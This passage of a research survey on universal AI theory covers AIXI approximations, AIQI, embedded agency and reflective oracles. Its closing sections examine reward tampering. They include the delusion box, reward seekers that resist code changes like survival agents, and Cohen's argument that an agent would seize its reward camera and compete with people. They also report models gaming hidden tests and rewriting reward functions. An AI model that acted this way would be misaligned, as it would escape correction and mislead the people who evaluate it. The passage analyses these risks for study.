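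This suggests a simpler computable agent than AIXItl, which has to find proofs about candidate programs. A designer can run the approximation for a fixed time and use its latest guess, which approaches AIXI's choice as the time increases. AIXItl has no such guarantee. The thesis describes a universal machine that would misbehave if a certain program ever halted. The program never halts, but AIXItl's proof system cannot prove this, so AIXItl never accepts any candidate, however high its limits are.

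### MC-AIXI-CTW: a small agent built from the formula

Veness, Ng and colleagues built the first practical agent derived directly from AIXI (*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, 2010). Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces the two parts of AIXI's formula that make it impossible to compute.

For prediction, the agent uses context tree weighting instead of averaging over all computable environments. This method predicts each bit from the bits just before it. One model might use only the last bit, while another uses the last bit if it is 0 and the last three if it is 1. With contexts of up to 5 bits, there are 458,330 such models. The method averages over all of them, giving simpler ones more weight. Its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the context. In several games, the agent used contexts of up to 96 bits.

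The agent plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures and concentrates on promising actions. In one game, the agent has four actions, can receive two different percepts and looks 12 steps ahead. That gives 8¹², or about 69 billion, possible futures for each move, and the agent sampled 500.

With such a short horizon, the agent overlooks many of the long-term benefits of exploring, so Veness and colleagues also had it take random actions, often at first and less often later.

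They tested it on nine small problems without telling it the rules:

- **Grid:** The agent has to reach one corner of a 4 × 4 grid, but its observations reveal nothing about where it is.
- **Tiger:** One door hides gold worth 10, and the other hides a tiger that costs 100. Listening costs 1 and gives the right answer 85% of the time. After one answer, opening a door has an expected value of −6.5. After two answers that agree, it is worth about 6.7, so the agent should listen at least twice.
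- **Rock-paper-scissors:** An opponent who has just won with rock always plays rock again, and otherwise plays at random. The best strategy is to play scissors until rock beats it, then play paper. This earns an average of 0.25 per round.
- **Kuhn poker:** This game uses three cards, and the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy. The best possible average is 1/18 of a chip per round.
- **Pac-Man:** The agent sees only nearby walls and limited clues about ghosts and food. Nobody knew the best policy, so this problem tested how well the method scaled.

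The others were two mazes, a longer version of the tiger problem and tic-tac-toe against a random opponent. Kim and Lee report that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally in the grid, rock-paper-scissors and poker games, but that this takes far more computing than their experiments allowed.

In 2010 it was unclear whether AIXI could lead to a working program, and MC-AIXI-CTW showed that it could. The program is weaker evidence that AIXI is a good guide to building larger agents. Both of its main components adapt existing methods, and it gives up universality because it cannot learn patterns that depend on anything beyond its context. Genewein and colleagues warn that brute-force approximations would need very rapidly growing computing power for only linear gains in Legg-Hutter intelligence.

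### AIQI: a universal agent without an environment model

AIQI, the model-free counterpart to AIXI that Kim and Lee introduced in February 2026, predicts the total discounted reward over the next H steps for each action. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward, but with a small probability τ it chooses at random.

AIQI cannot check each prediction immediately, because the actual total is not available until H steps later. It therefore uses several predictors in rotation, each responsible for one step in every N, so that the earlier results a predictor needs are complete before it is used again.

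Kim and Lee proved that AIQI's value eventually stays within any chosen margin of the best value, with probability 1. The theorem requires a grain of truth, meaning here that the predictors give some weight to the true pattern of AIQI's own future rewards. With γ = 0.9, AIQI can get within a margin of 0.1 by acting at random once in 1,000 steps, looking 66 steps ahead and rounding the reward totals to 1,000 levels. The theorem sets no limit on how long this takes. It also doesn't keep AIQI out of traps, since its random actions will eventually include one it can't recover from.

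AIXI lacks this guarantee, but that does not make model-free agents better, because the guarantee comes from exploration. Kim and Lee prove the same result for Self-AIXI, a relative of AIXI that models its environment, once it also takes random actions.

AIQI can do worse than AIXI when it learns from somebody else's behavior. Suppose opening a safe takes five correct moves and gives a reward of 1, while any incorrect first move gives 0.2. A person who starts the correct sequence finishes it only one time in ten. After watching this person, AIQI values starting the sequence at 0.1 and avoids it. An agent with a model of the safe could work out that finishing the sequence would give a reward of 1.

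Kim and Lee also compared a computable version of AIQI with MC-AIXI-CTW on the grid, rock-paper-scissors and poker games, with eight runs each. AIQI earned more reward for the same computing time in all three, because it does not simulate futures. The comparison somewhat favors AIQI, because Kim and Lee kept the running time manageable by stopping MC-AIXI-CTW after 10,000 steps, compared with 100,000 for AIQI, and by letting it sample only 40 futures per move in the grid game. The result shows that AIQI needs less computation, but not that it would play better if both agents had plenty of time.

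### Whether a general agent must contain a world model

AIQI seems to contradict a theorem from a year earlier. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, which they define as an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state.

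Their proof shows how to extract these probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot's charger works on 80% of attempts. Somebody asks the robot to bet on whether the charger will work at most k times in 100 attempts or more than k times. A competent robot bets on "more" when k is 70 and on "at most" when k is 90. The value of k at which it switches, near 80, reveals the probability, even if nothing in its program stores that number.

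The error in the extracted probability has this limit:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate. For goals with up to n steps in sequence, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. With P = 0.8, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.06. For n = 10,001, it is at most about 0.006. The bound does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because their choices may contain no information about these probabilities.

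Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. They still recovered a fairly accurate model, and its average error fell as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

The original theorem covers deterministic agents that can observe the full state of a finite environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the requirements of determinism and full observation, and shows that less general agents must also contain a model.

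These theorems are compatible with AIQI because they concern a different kind of agent. Richens and colleagues assume that somebody can give the agent many different goals, while AIQI maximizes one reward. A robot that only has to dock can do so perfectly without its policy revealing what would happen if it went elsewhere. The theorem also shows only that the agent's policy contains the information in a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A designer can therefore leave out an explicit world model, but an agent that handles many long tasks must still learn the information such a model would contain.

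### Training neural networks toward universal prediction

Neural networks offer another way to approximate the predictive half of AIXI. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues generated random programs, ran them on a universal machine and trained networks to predict the output one symbol at a time. Short programs turn up more often by chance, so the best possible predictor for this data is a version of Solomonoff's, limited to programs that run within the time allowed. The results suggested that networks can learn general prediction strategies from such data.

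This approach uses the part of the theory that Leike and Hutter's results do not undermine, since the choice of machine adds only a constant to a predictor's total error. It does not solve the exploration problem, because an agent that planned with such a network could still settle for a poor action and never discover a better one.

A fair test of the theory's usefulness would compare two groups of networks of the same size, trained with the same amount of computing. One group would train partly on the output of random programs, and the other only on ordinary data. If the first group consistently learned unfamiliar tasks faster, and its lead grew with network size, the theory would have contributed something engineers could use. A similar test for agents would give an approximation of AIXI and a standard reinforcement learner the same amount of computing on tasks that neither agent's developers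 had seen in advance. The dispute over optimality needs different evidence, namely a limit on how much reward AIXI can lose in a finite time when its universal Turing machine is chosen before the environment is known.

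## Can an agent be modelled as separate from its environment?

The theorems for and against AIXI's optimality assume that only actions and percepts pass between agent and environment. No physical machine is isolated in this way, and researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some treat the separation as a useful simplification, like the frictionless surfaces in physics textbooks, and even Orseau and Ring, who want to replace it, call it "quite successful as a working hypothesis". Others think it is an error that becomes more serious as the agent becomes more powerful.

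The more an agent can do, the more its actions can affect the agent itself in ways that the standard model leaves out. A backgammon program can only choose moves, so nothing it does affects the memory that stores it. A coding agent that can run commands may be able to edit its own files, start copies of itself or fill the disk it runs on. It is also more likely to deal with other agents that try to predict it.

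### What breaks when the agent is inside

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare two imaginary characters in *Embedded Agency*. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller and can hold every possible game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. Demski and Garrabrant consider AIXI a good model of Alexei and accept that, under some assumptions, it does reasonably well in every computable environment, but they know of no comparable model of Emmy.

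One difficulty is that Emmy is smaller than her world. A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses that includes the truth, then rules out the others. But a robot with 8 gigabytes of memory cannot store the exact state of a building whose computers hold a million gigabytes. Every hypothesis it can store is false in some detail, so Bayes's rule can only shift its confidence among false hypotheses. The robot may still predict well enough to be useful, but the usual convergence theorems no longer guarantee this.

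Another difficulty is that Emmy's actions are part of the world she is reasoning about. Alexei's game takes button presses from outside and turns them into pictures, so he can compare what different presses would do. Suppose an agent that wants as much money as possible can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. If it knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the ten, the probability that it takes the five is 0. Its expected value given that it takes the five is then 0/0, which is undefined.

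An agent that reasons by proof can even end up with the five. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that searches for proofs about what it would get for taking each bill. If it proves that the five would bring more, it takes the five. If it finds no such proof, it takes the ten. Now consider this statement, P: "If I take the five, I get $5, and if I take the ten, I get $0." The program goes wrong as follows:

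1. If P had a proof, the program would find it, given enough time, and take the five.
2. The first half of P would then be true.
3. The second half would be true as well, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
4. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the program can prove this.
5. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. So P has a proof, and the program takes the five.

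The program never discovers its mistake because it never takes the ten. Few real systems choose actions by searching for such proofs, so the example is mainly a warning about one way of formalizing self-knowledge. More generally, Demski and Garrabrant warn that an agent may avoid a good action because of a false belief about it, and then never test that belief.

Finally, Emmy is made of the same kind of parts as the rest of her world. Other things can alter those parts, and the parts can work against one another. For example, if an agent starts a subprogram to raise money for a project, the subprogram may raise money in ways that harm the project.

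### Whether AIXI or a Gödel machine can foresee changes to its code

According to Orseau and Ring, neither AIXI nor the Gödel machine can predict outside changes to its own code, "even in principle". This is literally true of AIXI, because its code is not part of any environment it considers. But AIXI can predict much of what such a change would do. Some programs in its mixture describe a world in which, once it enters the workshop, its actions stop having any effect and its percepts become those of a robot that fetches tools. These programs predict the same loss of cleaning rewards that reprogramming would cause. An AIXI robot that had watched technicians reprogram other robots could give them enough weight to go around the workshop. It could not represent a change that turned it into an AIXI agent with a different goal, because that agent's behavior would be uncomputable.

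Orseau and Ring are right about the Gödel machine as Schmidhuber specifies it, although the machine does have axioms about its hardware. As he describes them, these axioms specify how certain parts of memory, not including the inputs, can change from one cycle to the next. The environment axioms cover only how the world produces those inputs. Neither set describes any other way for the environment to act on the machine, so a technician who swapped a memory chip could make the axioms false.

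"Even in principle" goes too far, though. In Schmidhuber's general definition, the next content of memory depends on the state of the environment as well as on the present content of memory:

s(t) = F(s(t − 1), Env(t − 1))

A designer could therefore add an axiom stating that certain bits may change when somebody opens the case. Schmidhuber also allows for hardware that makes random errors, and he gives the example of a robot that dies if it runs out of fuel or falls off a cliff. Orseau and Ring mention one exception, in which outsiders submit new code with a proof that it is better. They call this a restricted form of outside modification because the machine can refuse the code. Adding such axioms is difficult in practice because the designer would have to know in advance what kinds of interference to expect and how likely each one is.

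### Worlds that contain another AIXI

Other agents pose a problem even if they never modify the agent's code. When two AIXI agents play a game against each other, each one's hypotheses exclude its true environment, because that environment contains the other AIXI, whose choices are uncomputable. Each agent therefore lacks a "grain of truth" (a prior that gives the true environment positive probability) and isn't guaranteed to learn to predict the other.

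*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why adding the missing hypothesis doesn't solve the problem. If agent 1 adds agent 2's strategy to its list of hypotheses, its predictions change, and its best strategy may change too. Agent 2 then has to add that new strategy to its own list, which may change agent 2's best strategy, and so on. A solution needs a class of strategies that already contains the best replies of agents whose hypotheses come from that class.

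Game theorists have worked on this since 1993, when Kalai and Lehrer studied Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game. If each player assigns some probability to the others' actual strategies, play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Kalai and Lehrer also gave a small class of strategies that meets this condition in the prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until a certain round, or until another player defects, and then defects forever. The best reply to an unknown player from this class is always a strategy in the class. But the class works only for this known game. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) write in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that it took 22 years to find a richer class.

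### Reflective oracles

The richer class relies on a reflective oracle. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that can use that same oracle, so these questions don't require a stronger one. An oracle for the halting problem answers questions only about ordinary programs, so questions about machines that use it would need a stronger oracle, and so on without end.

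Each question has the form "Is the probability that this machine outputs heads greater than p?" The oracle has to answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

This exception prevents a paradox. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether the machine is more likely to output heads than tails, then outputs the opposite of the prediction. Any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle picks either answer with equal probability, the machine outputs heads exactly half the time, and the rules allow a random answer in that case.

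The same thing happens in matching pennies, where the first player wins if two coins match and the second wins if they differ. If the oracle implied that the second player shows heads 60% of the time, the first player would always show heads. The second player would then always show tails, which contradicts the 60%. The only consistent answer is that both players show heads half the time.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) applied this idea to agents like AIXI. It considers the class of environments that machines with a reflective oracle can produce. A Bayesian agent that plans over this class can itself run on such a machine, so the class includes environments containing other, equally powerful Bayesian agents.

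Wyeth and colleagues later found that the 2016 work had not fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, because its convergence result was for Thompson sampling. They completed the solution by proving that Bayesian players approach an approximate Nash equilibrium in any known computable repeated game. For unknown games, they showed that players who use Thompson sampling become almost certain to play close to a best reply, even if they start out unaware that other players exist.

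Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so a program can approximate these strategies in the limit, but this does not make them practical.

The solution is also delicate. Earlier impossibility theorems apply to matching pennies with tiny random changes to the payoffs. Heads and tails then almost never have exactly equal value, so rational players stop randomizing and cannot learn to predict each other. The oracle class avoids this result because it is countable, which rules out arbitrary changes to the payoffs, and because the oracle can adjust the players' beliefs until the two values are exactly equal.

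The assumption that all players use the same oracle is more doubtful. In a game with several equilibria, the oracle in effect determines which one everybody expects. Robots from two different manufacturers would have no obvious reason to share an oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption hard to justify for people too, though they suggest it might fit people who share a culture. Their theorems show that agents of equal power can hold consistent beliefs about one another, but not that agents built separately would arrive at such beliefs.

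### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI models its environment but not itself. It plans its future actions from scratch at every step. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) replaces most of this planning with prediction. Its agent, Self-AIXI, keeps one weighted list of possible environments and another of policies it might be following. It estimates the value of each action, assuming it will then behave as it predicts, and takes the action with the highest estimate. That choice becomes new evidence about its policy, so the agent gradually learns to predict its own improvements.

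Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's performance approaches AIXI's under two assumptions. One is that Self-AIXI's list of policies includes its actual policy, which is another grain-of-truth problem. Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct a class that meets this condition.

The other assumption is roughly that the agent does not misjudge untried actions much more than the ones it takes. Suppose a robot can earn 0.3 in the hall or go through a door to a button that pays 1. If it expects to press the button only 20% of the time, it values the door at 0.2 and stays in the hall. It would in fact press the button every time, but it never learns this because it never goes through the door. Catt and colleagues conjecture that their agent avoids such cases, and Wyeth and colleagues note that nobody has shown this for any choice of environments and policies. Kim and Lee's later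 proof is for a version of the agent that sometimes acts at random, which ensures that it tries the door.

In a small experiment, Catt and colleagues compared approximations of the two agents in five environments. Self-AIXI did better in three and equally well in the other two. This suggests that self-prediction can save computation, but the agent is still modelled as outside its environment, because the lists of environments and policies remain separate.

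### Cooperation between similar agents

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* merges the two lists. Each hypothesis, λ, describes a whole universe that includes the agent. Such an agent learns from its own actions as well as from its percepts. After it takes action a, each hypothesis gets the weight

w(λ | ha) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

Here ρ(a | h) is the average probability that the hypotheses assigned to that action. An ordinary Bayesian agent does not update the weights at this point, because its own choice is not evidence about the environment.

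The difference matters when the environment contains similar agents. Suppose an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against a program much like itself. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. The agent assigns probability 0.4 to both cooperating, 0.4 to both defecting, and 0.1 to each of the two mixed outcomes.

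If the agent cooperates, the other program cooperates with probability 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, so cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. If the agent defects, the other program also defects with probability 0.8, so defecting has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8. The agent therefore cooperates. With these payoffs, it does so whenever it expects the two choices to match with a probability above 5/7, or about 71%.

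This way of choosing is called evidential decision theory. Causal decision theory counts only what an action brings about. The agent's choice has no effect on the other program, which cooperates with probability 0.5 either way. Cooperating is then worth 1.5 and defecting is worth 3, so an agent using causal decision theory defects. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential rule partly because it makes cooperation possible, so the cooperation they obtain is not evidence that the rule is correct. Their other, more practical reason is that language models also predict actions and observations in a single sequence.

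The agent can expect another program to resemble it without reading that program's code. Two copies of a 1,000-bit program take little more than 1,000 bits to describe, because the description can reuse the first copy, while any particular pair of unrelated 1,000-bit programs takes about 2,000. A universal prior therefore gives more weight to universes in which agents resemble each other. In reality, agents might resemble each other because they share a base model or because they separately found the same solution to a task.

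The framework avoids the 0/0 in the five-and-ten problem by requiring ρ to give every action nonzero probability. This makes the comparison well defined, but not necessarily reliable. If the agent is almost certain to take the ten, its estimate for the five depends on the few unlikely universes in which it takes the five.

Meulemans and colleagues also need a grain of truth for their agents. They obtain it with either a reflective oracle or a new kind of predictor that can reason about universes whose agents use the same predictor. They prove that this predictor exists, but their proof doesn't show how to build it. Joint AIXI, a related agent by Wyeth and Hutter, uses neither. It predicts actions and percepts together using an ordinary universal prior, so its own behavior lies outside its hypotheses, and it fails to learn certain uncomputable sequences.

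The merged model lets Emmy reason about herself and her copies. However, its agents have unlimited computing power, so it does not make her smaller than her world. It also still divides every history neatly into actions and percepts.

### What it means for a history to end

Emmy can also die, but AIXI has no explicit way to represent its own death. Some of AIXI's hypotheses do predict only a finite history, because their programs stop producing percepts. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* compares two ways to interpret the probability that such hypotheses don't assign to any next percept.

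In its example, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each use of action 2 has a 50% chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. Rewards at successive steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking action 1 therefore has a total value of 1.

If we treat the missing probability as the chance of death, the agent earns nothing after the history ends. Always taking action 2 is then worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, so the agent chooses action 1.

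If it means ignorance, the hypothesis has merely stopped making predictions, and anything might follow. Wyeth and Hutter consider an agent that assumes the worst, so it counts the lowest reward in this example, 1, for every missing step. That adds another 2/3 to the value of action 2, bringing it to 4/3, and the agent now chooses action 2.

The two interpretations agree if the lowest possible reward is 0, because the worst continuation then earns nothing, just like death. They differ sharply if all rewards are negative. Under the death interpretation, an agent that loses 1 at every step would prefer to die, since death stops the losses. Under the ignorance interpretation with worst-case reasoning, the agent would assume that the losses continue after the history ends.

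Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches an agent's real chance of death, and they concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. The death interpretation is especially doubtful for physical agents. A program can describe the battery fire that destroys a robot and then the ashes, so there is no reason for its predictions to stop at the robot's destruction.

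### Where the boundary lies

Both sides of the dispute take for granted that there is an agent to separate from its environment or to place inside it. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether something is an agent at all depends on choices made by the observer. They start from four conditions for agency, and argue that each requires such a choice:

- **A boundary:** A person using a stick may count as one system with it or as two. In a learning program, the boundary can enclose a whole neural network or just its last few layers, and moving it can change which policy is optimal.
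- **Being the source of its actions:** A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it is not the source of its fall. But whether a causal analysis identifies a system as an agent depends on which variables the analyst includes.
- **A goal:** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have the goal of setting it to 20°. A reward of 0 for everything is consistent with any behavior.
- **Adaptation:** A fixed policy responds to its inputs, but it always responds to the same input in the same way. Whether this counts as adapting depends on which changes in behavior the observer considers meaningful.

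Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to future work. Their case is strong for the boundary, where the choice has mathematical consequences, but weaker where they call the choice arbitrary, because some boundaries support better predictions than others. Separating an agent from its environment is therefore more a modeling decision, which can be wrong, than a fact about agents. For example, if outsiders can rewrite a robot's memory chip, a model that treats the chip as a fixed part of the agent will make mistakes that treating it as part of the environment can avoid.

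A misplaced boundary could do real damage. Suppose developers tell an agent that everything it can reach is simulated, but a misconfiguration has connected it to the internet. If the agent believes them, it may break into real systems, thinking they are part of the test. An agent modelled as separate from its environment could avoid this if it had more accurate beliefs, so the example is a reason to distrust a stated boundary but not to stop modelling agents as separate.

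Researchers could test whether the error from modelling an agent as separate from its environment grows with the agent's power. They could give two agents the same computing budget and put them in an environment where other programs can copy them, overwrite their files and use up their memory. One agent would model only its surroundings and treat interference as an ordinary hazard. The other would also predict its own actions and changes to its own code. Separation would be a safe simplification if the first agent kept up as both became more capable, but not if the second agent's lead widened, as critics expect.

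The theoretical question is whether an agent smaller than its world needs a model of itself to do well. Reflective oracles let an agent's hypotheses include worlds with equally powerful agents, but this approach still requires one of the hypotheses to be exactly true, which can't be guaranteed for such an agent. A bound on how much reward the agent loses when all its hypotheses are slightly false would answer the question.

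## Is reward enough to specify a goal?

If the reward comes from outside the agent, a capable agent may be able to reach whatever produces it. Dewey argued that a reward maximizer would then take control of its owner's reward button instead of cleaning the floors. Whether he was right depends on what counts as a reward maximizer. AIXI's equation makes it one by definition, but a neural network trained with rewards may have learned to pursue something else. Researchers also disagree about whether a different kind of goal would avoid the problem.

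### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau place an imaginary device, the delusion box, between the agent and the world. One part of each action affects the world as usual, and the other is a program for the box, which can change what the agent observes next. At first the box passes observations on unchanged. The box represents any way an agent might alter its own inputs, such as rewiring the hardware that delivers its reward.

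Ring and Orseau compare four agents that plan like AIXI but have different goals:

- **The reward seeker** maximizes total reward. It programs the box to show a reward of 1, the maximum, at every step.
- **The goal seeker** earns a utility of 1, once, when its observations match its goal. It programs the box to show it those observations.
- **The prediction seeker** earns 1 whenever it predicts its next observation correctly. It programs the box to produce a sequence that is easy to predict.
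- **The knowledge seeker** tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. It doesn't keep using the box, because observations that it wrote itself teach it nothing about the world.

An agent may not be sure that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using it. Per step, using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), which assumes that the agent would earn the full reward of 1 in any world without a box. A reward-seeking agent will therefore use the box if P exceeds 1 / (2 − r̄), and may also use it at a lower P. If the agent expects to earn 0.5 without using the box, that threshold is two-thirds.

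The goal seeker can need much less certainty, because its utility halves with every step of delay. If the box can fake success in two steps and real success takes five, the goal seeker uses the box once P exceeds 2⁻³, or one in eight.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge seeker may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. It avoids deceiving itself, but that doesn't make it useful, since it has no reason to clean a floor unless cleaning teaches it something. Their result about the goal seeker is also limited, because they define its goal in terms of observations alone, so a convincing fake counts as success.

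### Why the reward seeker tries to survive

A reward seeker with a delusion box might seem harmless if its code can't be changed, because it could set its reward to 1 and then do nothing. Ring and Orseau conclude that it behaves like a survival agent when the environment can rewrite its code. Their result is for a case in which the code can take only two forms: the original reward seeker, or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to show a reward of 0.

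The original program sets the box to show 1, so the reward is 1 if the code is intact and 0 if it is not. This is exactly the survival agent's utility function. The reward seeker can also stay alert to threats, because it needs to fake only the reward, not its other observations. The goal seeker and the prediction seeker have to replace what they see, which hides threats from them. Ring and Orseau suggest that such an agent might first find a safe place by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and only then use the box.

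The equivalence holds for an agent that already knows its environment, although Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to approach the same behavior. It also depends on the replacement program, because the original would have no reason to resist a replacement that also set the reward to 1.

### A number on a box

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has discovered how to alter its inputs. In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne give a reason why an advanced agent would look for a way to do this. Cohen and Hutter summarize the argument in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation.

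In one thought experiment, a magic box displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen: the reward equals the number on the box, or it equals the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, which disproves the first hypothesis. From then on, the agent tries to control what the camera sees.

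In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen sets out six assumptions behind the argument:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't start with an overwhelming bias toward the hypothesis its designers intended.
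4. Testing the hypotheses costs little.
5. The agent has enough possible actions that some of them would let it take control of its reward for good.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat people who try to stop it, if winning is possible.

Suppose the box always shows 0.6 and the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 1%. Testing it means giving up a reward of 0.6 for one step. If the hypothesis is true and nobody interferes, the agent can earn 1 instead of 0.6 at every later step. With 1,000 steps left, the expected gain is 0.01 × 0.4 × 999, or about 4, so the test is worthwhile. With five steps left, the expected gain is 0.016, so the agent should leave the camera alone.

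An agent with a long future would also keep working to protect its reward, because raising the probability of a perfect reward from 99.9999% to 99.99999% still increases the expected total. In Cohen and Hutter's account, the agent would compete with people for all usable energy to protect its camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and human interference.

Cohen accepts that the argument does not apply to some agents. For a chess program, the hypothesis "I get a reward for winning" is far simpler than one about a computer on Earth that evaluates the game, so the third assumption fails. The fourth assumption fails for an agent that cares only about its next few rewards, because a test would use up too much of its time. He has also designed an agent that violates the second assumption.

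The third assumption is the most open to dispute because it concerns the agent's prior. Leike and Hutter showed that a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI from ever trying an action, so a prior could in principle also keep an agent from testing its camera. Nobody knows how to build that bias into a general agent. Cohen considers a simple attempt in which the designers stage the paper trick themselves and press a button to tell the agent that those rewards don't count. But the agent can then conclude that reward equals whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button.

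The argument is hard to test because an agent that can't yet overpower people has a reason to behave well. Cohen expects such an agent not to tamper with its reward, because people would shut it down if it did.

### What reward does during training

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reinforcement learning does not generally produce reward optimizers, at least with policy gradient methods. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

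His example is a robot that gets a reward whenever it puts trash in a can. A policy gradient makes the computations that led to the reward more likely to run again. Those computations recognize trash, pick it up and carry it. If the robot later learns that a button delivers the reward, it has no reason to press the button, because it has learned to care about trash. It may even avoid the button, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of picking up trash.

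Turner also rejects the argument that because training selects for high reward, it must produce reward optimizers. Evolution selected for organisms that pass on their genes, but people do not organize their lives around passing on as many as possible. If the trash is always red, training selects for collecting red objects just as strongly as for collecting trash or earning reward.

The two sides often mean different things by "reinforcement learning". It can be a definition of optimal behavior, as in AIXI's equation, where predicted reward determines each action. It can also be a training method, such as a policy gradient, where reward is used only to update the network, which can run without reward once trained.

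| Claim | Agent that chooses by a reward formula | Network trained with rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It seizes its reward channel if that has the highest expected reward | True by definition | True only if training produced a reward optimizer |
| It can do this without ever having done it before | Yes, because it can predict the result | Only if it generalizes from other behavior |
| Success makes it more likely to do this again | Yes, if success raises its estimate of the reward | Yes, if this happens during training |

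A policy gradient can directly reinforce only actions that occur. If a network has a one-in-a-billion chance of seizing its reward in each training run, the chance that it does so at least once in a million runs is about 0.1%, so training is unlikely to reinforce this behavior directly. The same reasoning doesn't apply under the conditions of Q-learning's convergence theorem, which require the agent to try every action infinitely often, including pressing the reward button.

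Turner accepts that AIXI would seize its reward, but doubts that this matters for trained systems. The dispute is about algorithms that fall between AIXI and a simple policy gradient. *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. This view is easiest to defend for an agent that learns to predict reward and then searches for plans with high predicted reward, because it uses those predictions in each decision.

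Cohen replies that some tasks force an agent to work out its goal as it acts. An agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games has to treat the score as evidence of what it should be doing. If it gets very good at this, he argues, it must be trying to raise the score, whatever we call it. This reply is strong for agents that constantly face new goals, but weaker for a robot that does one job.

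Language models also weaken Turner's position. The robot in his example learns about trash long before it learns about reward, but a language model has already read about reward, graders and tests when reinforcement learning begins. It can therefore reason about them from the start, and training can reinforce that reasoning if it leads to a high score.

### Gaming a test and seizing the reward channel

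A coding model can earn an undeserved reward by gaming the test, for example by writing a program that recognizes the test inputs and prints the expected answers. It can also tamper with the reward by changing the code that calculates it. Gaming exploits a poor measurement without changing how the reward is calculated, so only tampering supports the predictions of Dewey, Ring and Orseau, and Cohen.

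The evidence for gaming is now strong. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by the evaluation group METR. The model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn the contents of a hidden test set. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

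The evidence for tampering is much weaker. In 2024, Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward functions, although nobody had trained them to. This happened in fewer than 1% of trials, but further training against gaming did not eliminate it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the overall evidence on reward hacking as "weakly plausible", because the rates were low and the training conditions were artificial.

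### Does a trained model care what the grader rewards?

A model can game a test out of habit, without representing the grader. In their summary of *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to skip difficult tests automatically. Another model might think constantly about the grader and still behave well, because it expects good behavior to score highly. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

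To measure this, they made two copies of a model and gave them opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on invented articles, memos and textbooks in which the grader rewards one coding style and users prefer another. They swapped the two preferences for the other copy. If the first copy uses the grader's style 80% of the time and the second uses that same style 30% of the time, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that followed the users would have a negative gap. Stating the preferences in a prompt would be less reliable, because a model might not believe them or might recognize that it is being tested.

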